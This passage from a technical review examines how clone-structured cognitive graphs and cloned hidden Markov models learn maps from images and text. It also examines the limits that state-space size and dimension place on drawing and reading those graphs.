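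It is also unclear how well people can use the drawings. George and colleagues, Guntupalli and colleagues and the two active-inference papers measure how well agents navigate, but none reports an experiment in which people used a drawn CSCG to predict an agent's behaviour or find a planted error. The closest they come is that Guntupalli and colleagues noticed false edges in some graphs of their 3D rooms, but they had built the rooms and knew what the graphs should look like. To test this properly, researchers could give people drawings without the floor plan, some with a false edge added, and ask them to find any error and predict which way the agent will go.

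## Learning the graph from images

A CSCG assigns a set of clones to each observation symbol, so it needs a fixed list of symbols before training starts. A camera doesn't supply such a list, because two pictures of the same corner almost never match pixel for pixel. If every image counted as a new symbol, no symbol would recur, and the graph would be a single chain with one node for each step of the agent's walk.

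Vector quantization sorts the images into a limited number of groups. An encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a vector, and a codebook stores $K$ reference vectors $c_1,\dots,c_K$. The symbol for the image is the index of the nearest reference vector,

$$k(x)=\arg\min_{k}\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2,$$

and the CSCG receives only this index. If two pictures of a corner in slightly different light get the same index, the model treats them as the same observation.

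The transformer of Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues applies the same formula to a vector computed from the whole history, so two places that look alike can have different codes. In a CSCG, the quantizer processes each image separately, so only the clones can separate places that look alike.

### Clustering views of 3D rooms

*Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* uses a simple quantizer on images from six simulated 3D rooms. The agent could move forward one metre or turn 90 degrees left or right, and it received colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Guntupalli and colleagues grouped these images with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that looks for reference vectors with a small average squared distance to the images nearest them. This reduced the 12,288 numbers in each image to one of 50 symbols.

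In principle, the codebook and the transitions could be learned together. Guntupalli and colleagues describe a model in which each state emits a symbol, and each symbol produces an image that is its reference vector plus random noise. They found it simpler to first treat all transitions as equally likely, which makes the order of the images irrelevant and reduces learning the codebook to a clustering problem. They then fixed the codebook and trained the transitions with EM.

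Each symbol received clones in proportion to the number of images in its group. The paper does not give the total number of states. The training walk in each room was 100,000 steps long according to the supplement, but about 50,000 according to the main text. The graphs had four nodes for each location, one per heading. For the larger environment built from four of the rooms, Guntupalli and colleagues used 80 symbols.

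Raju and colleagues give full counts for a simpler case, a seven-by-seven room in which the agent sees a patch of four by three cells. The room has 117 different views. With 50 clones per view, the model has 5,850 states and needs 196 of them to represent 49 locations with four headings each. They trained it on 50,000 steps. The views are exact grid patterns without noise, so the experiment tests whether a CSCG can handle headings but provides little evidence about camera images.

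K-means groups views by comparing their pixels, without regard to what happens next. Two views that differ only by a narrow door are likely to end up in the same group, even though the door matters for navigation. A change in lighting alters every pixel and can move a view to a different group, so Guntupalli and colleagues reran the clustering for rooms with new colours and lighting.

### Training the encoder with the graph

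With K-means, training the graph cannot correct an unhelpful grouping of the images. Nikzad and colleagues train the encoder and the graph together, so that errors in predicting the sequence can change the encoder. Their encoder is part of a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a neural network that compresses an image to a codebook entry and reconstructs the image from that entry. The encoder turns each image into 32 numbers before quantization.

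Gradient descent can't adjust the encoder through the index alone. A small change in the encoder's output either leaves the index the same or makes it jump to another value. Nikzad and colleagues therefore give the graph a probability for every codebook entry, which they call the soft codebook posterior:

$$\rho_n(k)=\frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert f(x_n)-c_k\rVert^2/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{l}\exp\bigl(-\lVert f(x_n)-c_l\rVert^2/\tau\bigr)}.$$

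The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in their experiments. As it approaches 0, all the probability goes to the nearest entry, which gives ordinary quantization.

These probabilities replace the fixed ones and zeros of the emission terms. If $\omega(z)$ is the symbol of state $z$, the forward recursion becomes

$$\alpha_1(z)=\pi(z)\,\rho_1(\omega(z)),\qquad \alpha_{n+1}(z')=\rho_{n+1}(\omega(z'))\sum_z\alpha_n(z)\,P(z'\mid z,a_n).$$

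The sum of the last messages measures how well the graph explains the walk, and its negative logarithm is the sequence loss. The recursion uses the probability of each destination given the action. This version of the model therefore doesn't learn how often the agent chooses each action, and the agent's habits alone don't lead to extra clones.

Suppose the encoder's output for an untidy digit has a squared distance of 1 from the entry for 4 and 3 from the entry for 9. The soft posterior is then 0.88 for 4 and 0.12 for 9. If the agent's last position and move give a clone of 9 a probability of 0.95 and a clone of 4 a probability of 0.05, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and normalizing gives 9 a probability of 0.72. The gradient then moves the encoder's output for this image towards the entry for 9. Raju and colleagues had already allowed uncertain observations to enter a CSCG as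 a distribution over symbols, but in their model inference in the graph did not change how images become symbols.

The soft recursion loses much of the CSCG's computational advantage because every state has some probability at every step. With ten symbols and 15 clones each, the model must consider 22,500 pairs of states per step, compared with 225 if it knew both symbols. For this reason, Guntupalli and colleagues assigned each image to a single symbol.

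The full training objective has four parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+0.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{commit}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{seq}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{div}}.$$

The first term is the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codebook entries, the third is the sequence loss per step, and the last penalizes uneven use of the symbols. Each codebook entry is updated by moving it towards a running average of the vectors assigned to it, rather than by the gradient.

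Nikzad and colleagues first train the VQ-VAE alone and remove any codebook entries it never uses. They then train the whole model together for 2,000 to 5,000 iterations, on stretches of 256 steps. Finally, they freeze the VQ-VAE and refine the transitions for another 1,000 to 5,000 iterations, with each image assigned to exactly one symbol.

### When every image gets the same symbol

The sequence loss has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every image the same symbol. The graph can then predict the next symbol perfectly, and the loss falls to zero. The true map of a static room also brings the loss close to zero, but only after the model has learned the whole room. A low sequence loss is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned a map.

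Nikzad and colleagues found that joint training collapsed the codebook in this way unless they balanced the losses. The sequence loss grows with the length of the sequence, while the reconstruction loss does not. With four equally common digits and no knowledge of the transitions, the sequence loss is about 1.39 per step, or 355 for 256 steps. The reconstruction loss is only around one, so training can reduce the total loss by making the symbols more predictable, even if the images are reconstructed badly.

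Dividing the sequence loss by the number of steps removes most of this imbalance. The weight $\lambda$ also starts near zero and rises to 1 over the first quarter of joint training, which gives the codebook time to settle. The remaining safeguard is the diversity penalty,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{div}}=\log K-H(\bar\rho),$$

where $\bar\rho(k)$ is the average probability of symbol $k$ across the images and $H$ is the entropy. It is zero only when all symbols are equally common. Nikzad and colleagues write that this balancing made the difference between learning a map and learning a single symbol, though they give no figures for runs without it.

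Equal use of the symbols is the wrong target for some environments. In the six-by-six room, one digit fills 16 of the 36 cells, so a perfect encoder would still incur a penalty. It could reduce the penalty by splitting that digit into two symbols, such as one for upright handwriting and one for slanted. With a weight of 0.1, an even split would lower the weighted penalty by about 0.03. But the handwriting varies at random, so having to predict which of the two symbols comes next would add about 0.31 to the sequence loss. The correct encoding therefore has the lower total loss here, but only because the sequence loss has ten times the weight.

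### Four worlds of handwritten digits

Nikzad and colleagues tested the system on four grid worlds modelled on the rooms of George and colleagues. Each cell has a digit, and on every visit the agent receives a new image of that digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each world, they trained the system on four to ten random walks of 10,000 steps. The state counts below include one extra state that marks the end of a sequence.

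| World | Places | Symbols | States | Purity, weighted by visits | Action accuracy | Recall of adjacencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 room with four digits | 16 | 4 | 21 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 5 maze with corridors | 19 | 6 | 31 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 room, uniform interior | 36 | 10 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 10 | 151 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

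Action accuracy is the share of place-action pairs for which the most probable destination is correct. It is more demanding than recall, but weak false edges hardly affect it because only the most probable destination counts. The six-by-six room has 144 such pairs, so an accuracy of 0.97 means about four errors.

These results depend on some knowledge of the worlds. The codebook has exactly as many entries as each world has digits, and the number of clones is close to what each map needs. In the six-by-six room, Nikzad and colleagues set the number of clones by hand, with 20 for the digit in the interior and four for each of the others. This reduced the number of states from 201 to 57 and the transition table from about 162,000 entries to 13,000, with no loss of recall.

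Guntupalli and colleagues' rule would have produced almost the same budget without a floor plan, although someone would still have had to choose the total number of clones. The interior digit accounts for 44 per cent of the visits, so it would have received about 25 of the 56 clones.

During the first phase, the encoder can also learn to classify the digits using the correct labels. Nikzad and colleagues describe this as optional and say the encoder learns to form symbols without it, but they do not say whether the runs in their main results used it. If they did, people supplied the categories that make the nodes easy to name, and the results would be weaker evidence that the system can form a readable map from images alone.

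### What a node's label now depends on

The transition table is as explicit as before, but the meaning of the labels is less certain. In the four-colour room, the experimenter defined the colours. A node in the new system has a symbol such as "symbol 7", whose meaning depends on which images the encoder assigns to it.

A reader can name a codebook index without a floor plan by looking at the images assigned to it. If they all show a 4, "4" is a reasonable name. This shows how the encoder treated those images, but a reader can't tell from its weights how it will treat a new one. The quantizer also cannot reject an image. It would give a picture of smoke the index of the nearest digit, and the graph would place the agent in a familiar cell. The distance to the nearest codebook entry could serve as a warning, but the graph does not show it.

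Encoder errors can also change the graph. Suppose a cell contains a 4, but the encoder assigns one image in thirty to the symbol for 9. After joint training, each image counts as one symbol, so on those visits the model has to be in a clone of 9, even if the context clearly indicates a 4. If it uses a spare clone of 9 with the same neighbours as the cell's usual node, the cell then has two nodes, one of them labelled with the wrong digit. It can instead use a clone that belongs to another cell, which creates false edges. Merging states with identical futures would not remove the extra node, because that procedure starts by separating states with different symbols.

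The symbols in the digit worlds are fairly consistent, but such errors seem to occur. Nikzad and colleagues find 0.09 to 0.18 nats of uncertainty about the symbol once the place is known. If all places had the same error rate and each place's errors all went to one wrong symbol, about 2 to 4 per cent of the images would get the wrong symbol. Some of the weak false edges may come from these images. A comparison with maps trained on clean symbols would help to settle this, but Nikzad and colleagues report edge scores only for maps trained on images.

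The pruned drawing would probably not show the problem. In the two overlapping rooms, the agent visits each cell about 115 times in 10,000 steps, so at an error rate of 3 per cent the extra node gets three or four visits. Its edges are therefore crossed far fewer times than the cutoff of 20.

An encoder can also make the graph merge places. For example, two corridors might be distinguishable only by the digits on their doors, a 3 and an 8. If the encoder gives both digits the same symbol, the model will use one set of nodes for both corridors. The graph will look tidy, and analyzing its transitions won't reveal the second corridor. Confusing the digits does less harm when the surroundings differ, because the clones can separate the places by context.

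In these worlds, an image carries no information about location beyond its digit, because the agent receives a random image of that digit each time. Only the clones can therefore separate cells with the same digit. In a real building, the encoder could learn to recognise a scratch on one wall and give two similar corridors different symbols. The graph might then be correct, but its transitions would not show why the model treats the corridors as different places.

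### Moving objects and a second network

Nikzad and colleagues describe their results as a proof of principle in controlled, static, two-dimensional worlds. They have not tested the system in environments that are 3D, visually richer, or changing over time. The earlier work with K-means shows that a CSCG can learn from 3D views, but it is not yet known whether joint training with a neural encoder also works on them. Nikzad and colleagues expect 3D views to require a larger network to process the images before quantization.

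One proposal for handling objects that move or appear is to add a recurrent neural network, which updates a set of internal numbers at each step. The clone graph would store the stable layout, and the recurrent network would track what changes. The graph would then not need a separate state for every combination of agent and object positions.

Nikzad and colleagues have proposed this system but not built it. It would put part of the world model outside the graph. A person could look up in the graph that a corridor leads to the lobby, but the information that a trolley is blocking it would be somewhere in the recurrent network's internal numbers. If the planner used both, a person could not predict the agent's route from the drawing alone.

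## Graphs learned from text

Nobody can check a graph learned from text against a true layout, because text has none. Text is still a useful test of the model class, because a cloned HMM treats letters or words the same way it treats colours in a room. The graphs are likely to look different, though, because a cell in a room has at most four neighbours, while a common letter can precede most of the alphabet.

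### Eight texts, one letter at a time

Dedieu and colleagues trained cloned HMMs on eight English texts. They reduced each text to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and used at most 750,000 characters for training. Every model had 30,000 states, an average of about 1,100 clones per symbol, so its transition matrix had 900 million entries.

The training portion of Blake's poems has only 29,912 characters, so a model with this much capacity could have memorised it. To prevent this, Dedieu and colleagues stopped training early, choosing when to stop by testing the model on held-out text.

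The table compares the results with those of three other methods in bits per symbol on new text, where lower is better. An n-gram model predicts each character from a fixed number of preceding ones. A sequence memoizer is a Bayesian model that combines contexts of many lengths. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a type of recurrent neural network. Guessing evenly among 27 symbols would score 4.75 bits per symbol.

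| Text | Training characters | Cloned HMM | n-grams | Sequence memoizer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's poems | 29,912 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| *Macbeth* | 79,646 | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| *Alice* | 118,931 | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| *Hamlet* | 130,101 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| *Paradise Lost* | 382,942 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| A book from the Calgary corpus | 638,677 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
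| *Moby-Dick* | 750,000 | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| *War and Peace* | 750,000 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.62 |

The cloned HMM did best on seven of the eight texts, but its lead over the sequence memoizer was close to zero on the three longest. Dedieu and colleagues were surprised to beat the LSTMs, and they expected LSTMs to win with more training data. They made the task easier for every method by replacing words that occurred only once in the training text, or only in the test text, with the word "rare". As a result, the test contained almost no words the models had not been trained on.

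Transformers trained on far more text have since replaced LSTMs as the standard, so these results don't show how a cloned HMM would compare with a current language model.

For *Paradise Lost*, setting close to 99 per cent of the matrix to zero still leaves about nine million transitions, or about 300 per state. The training text contains only about 383,000 steps from one character to the next, so most of these transitions can't represent a separate step. EM divides each step among several pairs of clones, and stopping it early leaves many steps still divided. Viterbi training, which tidied the graphs of rooms, would have left at most 383,000 transitions, though it might have made predictions less accurate.

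### Subgraphs that spell words

Dedieu and colleagues published fragments of the graph and did not try to draw all of it. Each fragment is a group that Infomap found in the transition matrix for *Paradise Lost*, and many spell words or parts of words. Short, frequent words tend to have their own groups, while longer and rarer words share groups with other words that contain the same strings of letters.

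One group produces both "battle" and "rattle", although "rattle" does not occur in the training text. Dedieu and colleagues explain that "battle" shares a clone of "t" with words that contain "rat", such as "grateful" and "generate". Suppose the graph contains these two paths, with subscripts for the clones that matter:

- b → a₁ → t₁ → t₂ → l → e, from "battle"
- r → a₂ → t₁ → e, from "grateful" and "generate"

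Both paths pass through t₁, and the next state depends only on the present one. If t₁ leads to t₂ with probability 0.3, it does so whether the word began with "ba" or "ra". The model can therefore start on the lower path, switch to the upper one at t₁ and spell "rattle".

The false sequence A-C-D arose in the same way, when A-C-E and B-C-D shared a single C. The graph does not distinguish that mistake from the English word that a shared state yields here. In this simplified version, t₁ also allows "bateful", and an r that follows g allows "grattle". A reader can find all these strings by following the edges, but has to know English to tell which are words.

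A test with scrambled words gives some idea of how often sharing helps. Dedieu and colleagues kept the first and last letters of each word in place and gave the model the letters between them without their order. The model trained on *Moby-Dick* then had to find the most probable path. It recovered 99 per cent of the words in passages from the book. On common English words absent from the book, it recovered 74 per cent of four-letter words but only 22 per cent of eight-letter words. The shared clones therefore capture something about English spelling beyond the words in the book, but they are much less reliable for long words.

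Individual states in these groups can have short names that describe their context. In the example, t₁ is "the t after *ba* or *ra*", much like "position 5, lap 3" on the track. However, the published groups are a selection, and Dedieu and colleagues do not report how many of the 30,000 states could be described so briefly.

### Templates with slots

Swaminathan and colleagues use whole words and other tokens as symbols. They want to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their account, a CSCG learns templates during training and fills them with new words when it reads a prompt.

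When a model has learned to reverse one list, in the form "[ A B C ] [ C B A ]", its graph is a chain in which each letter has two clones, one in the input list and one in the output list. The two clones of A form a slot, a group of clones that must always emit the same symbol. If the slots for A, B and C now emit K, M and N, the same chain produces "[ K M N ] [ N M K ]". The model can now reverse a list of symbols it has never seen, with no change to its transitions.

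This is the same operation as keeping a room's transitions and learning new colours, which Swaminathan and colleagues call rebinding. In a prompt, most of the words are familiar, so they change only the emissions that need it:

1. For each position in the prompt, compute the probability of every known word, given the words at all the other positions.
2. If the word that actually occurs there has a probability above a threshold, treat its clones as anchors and leave them alone.
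3. At the other positions, find the words that the model expected with a probability above the threshold. Their clones are candidates for a new word, unless they are anchors elsewhere in the prompt.
4. Run EM on the emissions of the candidates only, with all transitions fixed.

The brackets around a list serve as anchors that identify the prompt as containing lists, but several templates may fit. Suppose the prompt contains the example "[ K M N ] [ N M K ]", and the model has separate templates for reversal, a forward shift and a backward shift. In the reversal template, every slot receives the same symbol twice. In the forward-shift template, the output consists of the third, first and second slots. The first slot therefore receives K and then M, and the second receives M and then K. EM assigns each symbol a probability of 1/2 in both of these slots. The six symbols then have a probability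 of 1 under reversal and $(1/2)^4=1/16$ under the forward shift. Their probability under the backward shift is also 1/16. If all three templates were equally likely beforehand, reversal now has a probability of $16/18\approx0.89$.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested this on their own dataset, LIALT, which contains nine operations on lists and four on small matrices. The training data describe each operation in five wordings, such as "flip the list", followed by worked examples. Each of the two test sets has 100 prompts with symbols that did not occur in training. Prompts in the first set contain an instruction and an input, while those in the second contain one worked example and a new input, without an instruction.

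The number of clones greatly affected accuracy. Each token received clones in proportion to the number of different contexts it occurred in, and the researchers varied the ratio. The table shows accuracy after one round of EM on the prompt.

| Clones per distinct context | Correct, with an instruction | Correct, with one example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
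| 3 | 89% | 91% |

Surplus clones had helped EM escape local optima in the earlier experiments, and Swaminathan and colleagues give the same explanation here. Even the largest model had trouble with some operations. When told to move the columns of a matrix to the right, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time, although such figures are rough because each operation had only about eight prompts.

The only test on ordinary English used PreCo, a collection of texts with a preschool vocabulary. One prompt included the new word "terras" in the phrase "found life on other terras". The model predicted "planets" at this position, so it attached "terras" to the clones of "planets". It then filled a gap in a different sentence to give "seven other terras also go around the sun". The paper shows five such examples, all successful, but does not report accuracy on a larger set.

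Under the update rule, each clone that takes up the new word emits only that word. For the rest of the prompt, "terras" replaces "planets" at these clones rather than becoming a synonym. Anyone using a labelled drawing of the graph would have to change the labels for each prompt, but not the edges.

### Which language graphs the researchers drew

Swaminathan and colleagues drew the full graphs for two artificial datasets. In the Kamada-Kawai layout, the graph for one of them, LIALT, has thirteen loosely connected clusters, one per operation. They separately drew the circuit for reversing a list, with its states in the order the model passes through them.

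The other was GINC, a synthetic dataset of meaningless tokens. Five random processes, which its designers call concepts, generate the text from a shared vocabulary. With 50 clones per token, the graph forms five clusters, and a longer prompt concentrates the model's probability on one of them. This model correctly predicted the last token of eight- and ten-token examples at least 95 per cent of the time, but with ten clones per token, accuracy fell below 75 per cent. Both versions failed on concepts absent from the training data.

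These drawings show more than a few selected fragments, but the clusters reflect how the researchers built the datasets. GINC has five separate sources, and LIALT has thirteen separate operations with delimiters between the demonstrations. Ordinary English isn't divided this way, and Swaminathan and colleagues did not publish a graph for PreCo. They report model size only as clones per token or per context, without the total number of states, so a reader can't tell how large a graph the layout separated.

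Following the transitions helps explain the model's errors. In response to "reverse the list", the model once repeated each element instead. Swaminathan and colleagues trace this error to an instruction that leads into the wrong circuit. They suggest that the slash between the instruction and the first example may be the cause, since the same slash also separates the examples. Someone who suspected this could check where the edges from the instruction lead.

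In the preprint, Swaminathan and colleagues also suggest redirecting such a connection on purpose, by linking the last clone of a known instruction to a different circuit, so that every wording of the instruction would trigger a new task. They leave this for future work. They also conjecture that transformers use similar templates, but they did not look for them inside a transformer, so the readable circuits are evidence about CSCGs only.

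### Larger hidden Markov models of language

When the symbols are whole words, the cloning constraint requires many states. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model with 30,000 states would have only three clones per word. Chiu and Rush (2020), in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, write that the constraint rules out large vocabularies, and they relax it. Their model has 32,768 states in 128 groups. Each word belongs to one group, and any state in the group can emit it. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a group has about 80 words on average.

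Chiu and Rush measured perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain about the next one. On the Penn Treebank, their model reached 116, compared with 141 for a five-gram model, 89 for a small LSTM and 57 for the best LSTM in the comparison. These figures are dated, but the change to the model still matters for readability. A state no longer has a fixed word as its label. A neural network also computes the transition probabilities, using a formula that never gives exactly zero. The model remains explicit, but each of its roughly one billion possible transitions has some probability. Chiu and Rush mention interpretability as an advantage of HMMs and as a goal for future work, but their main results concern prediction, and they don't examine what any state stands for.

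More recent work uses HMMs to steer large language models. Researchers sample text from the language model and train an HMM to imitate it. If the output must contain a certain keyword, the HMM estimates how likely the keyword is to appear later. Let $\mathcal A$ be the event that it does. The next token then has the probability

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\mathcal A)\propto p_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p_{\text{HMM}}(\mathcal A\mid x_{\le t}).$$

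Suppose the language model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.4, and the HMM estimates that "ball" will appear later with a probability of 0.1 after "red" and 0.3 after "big". The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so "big" becomes twice as likely as "red". The HMM computes its estimates exactly using backward messages, whereas a language model would have to generate many possible continuations.

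*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced this approach, and *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to more general logical constraints. The later paper describes the HMM as a "white-box" approximation of the language model, but this transparency is mainly useful for calculation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which uses HMMs to steer attributes of the text, names tractability as their key advantage. There appears to be no published account of what the individual states of these distilled models represent.

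Such an account would have to start with the emissions. *Norm-Q* (2025), a paper on compressing HMMs, uses one with 4,096 states and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, distilled from the language model GPT2-large. About 206 million of its 223 million parameters specify which tokens each state emits. A cloned HMM doesn't learn these parameters because its emissions are fixed in advance. Even if someone named the distilled model's states, the names would describe the HMM, and GPT2-large might work quite differently.

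The evidence from text therefore supports a narrower claim than the floor plans did. All these HMMs are explicit, and a reader can name some states in the cloned ones from the letters or words around them. But neither Dedieu and colleagues nor Swaminathan and colleagues show a readable picture of a whole graph learned from ordinary English.

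## How size and dimension limit the drawing

A graph can be hard to draw because it has many nodes or because of how they connect. A street map of a large city has hundreds of thousands of junctions but is readable on a big enough sheet because each junction connects only to others nearby. Some much smaller graphs can't be laid out flat with connected nodes close together. A CSCG can have either problem once the agent must track more than its position.

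### Four nodes for every cell

In the seven-by-seven room of Raju and colleagues, where the agent saw 117 different views, the graph had four nodes per cell. Each cell needs one node per heading because the heading determines which neighbour a step forward leads to.

Raju and colleagues trained a second CSCG on the same room, with an agent that moved left, right, up or down and observed only the label of its current cell. The room had nine labels, and this model learned one node for each of the 49 cells. The graph with headings is four times as large, even though its observations are less ambiguous. A view matches 1.7 nodes on average, while a label matches 5.4.

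In the larger graph, turning connects the four nodes of a cell in a ring, and stepping forward leads from a north-facing node to the north-facing node of the next cell. This graph can't be drawn on a flat page without crossing edges. In any three columns and three rows, the north-facing nodes of each column form a chain, as do the east-facing nodes of each row. A single turn joins each column's chain to each row's chain in the cell where they meet. Shrinking every chain to a point can't introduce a crossing, and the resulting graph contains the puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity without crossing any pipes, which has no solution on a flat page.

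A layout can keep the seven-by-seven grid visible despite the crossings by placing the four nodes of each cell close together, so that edges cross only within a cell or between neighbouring cells.

Raju and colleagues also recovered the surfaces of a cube and a buckyball, a closed cage of pentagons and hexagons like the pattern on a football. The model can therefore close loops around a solid object. But the agent never leaves the surface, so two coordinates are enough to give its position. A mapmaker can flatten such a surface by making a hole in one face and stretching the hole until the rest of the surface lies flat inside it. The torus that Guntupalli and colleagues used as a layout is also a two-dimensional surface, but a grid covering it cannot be drawn flat without crossings. The agent cannot move freely in three dimensions, as a drone could, in any of these worlds.

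### One state for every combination

Heading multiplies the number of states by four. Other facts about the world multiply it further, as a room of 48 cells shows.

| What the model keeps track of | Number of states |
|---|---|
| The agent's cell | 48 |
| Its cell and heading | 192 |
| The same, and whether a door is open or shut | 384 |
| The same, and the position of an object that the agent can move to any cell | 18,432 |
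| The same, and the position of a second such object | 884,736 |

A CSCG is flat, meaning its states form a single list and have no internal parts. It therefore needs at least one state for every combination of facts about the world that affects what the agent could later observe. To see why, suppose the world is deterministic and the model predicts it perfectly. The model may spread its belief over several states, but each must predict the same future, or the overall prediction would not be certain, so two combinations with different futures can't share a state.

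The model doesn't need a separate state for every combination. If the two objects look and behave the same, swapping them changes nothing, so nearly half of the 884,736 states are redundant. If an object jumped to a random cell at every step, the model would not need to keep track of its position.

The largest model in the table contains 4,608 copies of the floor plan, one for each arrangement of the door and the two objects. Adding a wall between two cells would mean deleting 9,216 transitions, one in each direction in every copy. In the seven-by-seven room with headings, a training walk of 50,000 steps gave about 255 visits per state. The largest model would need about 226 million steps to match that. Nikzad and colleagues' gradient-trained version stores a value for every action and every ordered pair of states, so with three actions it would store about 2.3 trillion values for this model.

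### Splitting the state into parts

Factored models avoid this multiplication by describing a state with several variables, each with its own transitions. One kind is the factorial HMM, in which several hidden chains run side by side and jointly produce each observation. An ordinary HMM needs $2^{30}$ states, about a billion, to represent 30 bits of information about the past, while a factorial HMM needs 30 two-valued variables (*Classification of Human Whole-Body Motion using Hidden Markov Models*, 2016). Factorial HMMs also need fewer transition parameters. By the formulas in *Scaling Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (2016), ten two-valued chains need 20, while the equivalent ordinary HMM needs more than a million.

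For the room with two objects, the factored picture would have a 48-node floor plan for the agent, a ring of four headings, two nodes for the door and another 48-node floor plan for each object. That is 150 nodes instead of 884,736. The combinations don't need to be drawn, but they still exist, because every factorial HMM is equivalent to a flat one. *Tensorized algorithms and scalable filtering methods* (2026) relies on this equivalence to develop its methods.

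The small graphs are easier to read, but they leave out how the parts affect one another. In a factorial HMM, each chain changes independently of the others, but an agent's next cell depends on its heading, the door and whether an object is in the way. A usable model of the room would need links between the chains, or rules such as "a step fails if an object is in the cell ahead". A flat graph shows a blocked corridor as a missing edge, whereas a reader of the factored picture has to look at five small graphs at once and apply the rules.

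Inference also becomes harder. Suppose the agent hears a thud that either of two boxes could have made. Its beliefs about the boxes are now linked, since evidence that one box stayed in place is evidence that the other fell. To track this exactly, the model needs probabilities for combinations of positions, which brings back the large state space.

Planning has the same difficulty. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) uses factorial HMMs for problems in which a single hidden variable would need exponentially many values. With these models, exact optimal control is no longer feasible, so the planner has to approximate. An approximate planner can miss the best route, and a person who correctly worked out that route from the picture would then mispredict the agent's behaviour.

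CSCG researchers have made such divisions by hand. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* uses one model for the 105 locations in a maze and a second for the order of the four goals. A flat graph that combined locations with stages of the task would need up to 420 states, and the goals also move between blocks.

### Why a flat page runs out of room

The number of nodes and the dimension of the graph limit the drawing separately. A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen has room for 20,736 nodes placed ten pixels apart. The model with one movable object has 18,432 states, so its graph would fit if it were a flat grid. But the agent's position and the object's position each have two coordinates, so the graph has at least four dimensions.

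In a $d$-dimensional grid, each node has a neighbour on either side along each of $d$ axes. The number of nodes within $r$ steps of a given node is

$$N_d(r)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}2^k\binom{d}{k}\binom{r}{k}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of coordinates that change. The first two factors count the choices of coordinates and directions, and the last counts the ways to divide at most $r$ steps among those coordinates. For large $r$, the total grows as $r^d$.

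Now draw this part of the graph on a page so that no edge is longer than $L$ and no two nodes are closer than $\delta$. A node $r$ steps from the centre lies at most $rL$ away from it on the page. Put a disc of radius $\delta/2$ around every node. These discs don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger disc of radius $rL+\delta/2$. Comparing the areas gives

$$N_d(r)\le\left(\frac{2rL}{\delta}+1\right)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{L}{\delta}\ge\frac{\sqrt{N_d(r)}-1}{2r}.$$

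The number of nodes that fit on the page grows as $r^2$, while the number in the graph grows as $r^d$. For $d>2$, the ratio $L/\delta$ must therefore grow at least as fast as $r^{d/2-1}$, so a large drawing must either crowd its nodes together or place some neighbours far apart.

| Dimension of the grid | Nodes within 10 steps | Longest edge divided by smallest gap, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 221 | 1 |
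| 3 | 1,561 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8,361 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 134,245 | 18.3 |

In two dimensions, the area argument gives a lower bound of only 0.7 on the ratio. The ratio must be at least 1, because an edge can't be shorter than the smallest gap, and a square grid achieves exactly 1.

Three dimensions cause little trouble at this scale. Architects draw the floors of a building side by side, and a graph drawn this way stretches only the edges for stairs and lifts. Real buildings have few of these, so most of the graph stays flat. A rotatable three-dimensional plot also helps, since the number of nodes it can fit within radius $r$ is proportional to $r^3$. Graphs of higher dimension still become crowded in such a plot, but at a larger size.

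Two movable objects bring the dimension to six. Walls limit the growth, so the last row of the table overstates the problem for a small room. If we ignore the heading and the door, and each step moves either the agent or one object by one cell, the 48-cell room has 110,592 combinations of positions, all within 21 steps of a central one. By the same formula, some edge must be at least 7.9 times as long as the smallest gap, and an actual layout could be considerably worse.

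### More edges than a flat drawing allows

Crossings and crowding are separate problems. A binary tree can be drawn without crossings, but the number of nodes doubles with every step from the root, so a drawing of a large one soon runs out of space. There is enough room to draw the graph with four headings per cell, but it can't be drawn without crossings.

A simple count shows that some graphs must have crossings under any layout. A connected drawing without crossings divides the page into regions, including the one outside the graph. If it has $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $f$ regions, Euler's formula gives $n-m+f=2$. Each region has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two regions, so $3f\le 2m$. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives

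$$m\le 3n-6.$$

A graph with n nodes can be drawn on a flat page without crossings only if it has at most 3n − 6 edges, provided it has at least three nodes and at most one edge between any two of them. The floor plan of the 48-cell room has 82 pairs of neighbours, well below its limit of 138. The map of two overlapping rooms that Nikzad and colleagues read out from all transitions above 0.01 has 87 places and about 950 edges, which exceeds its limit of 255.

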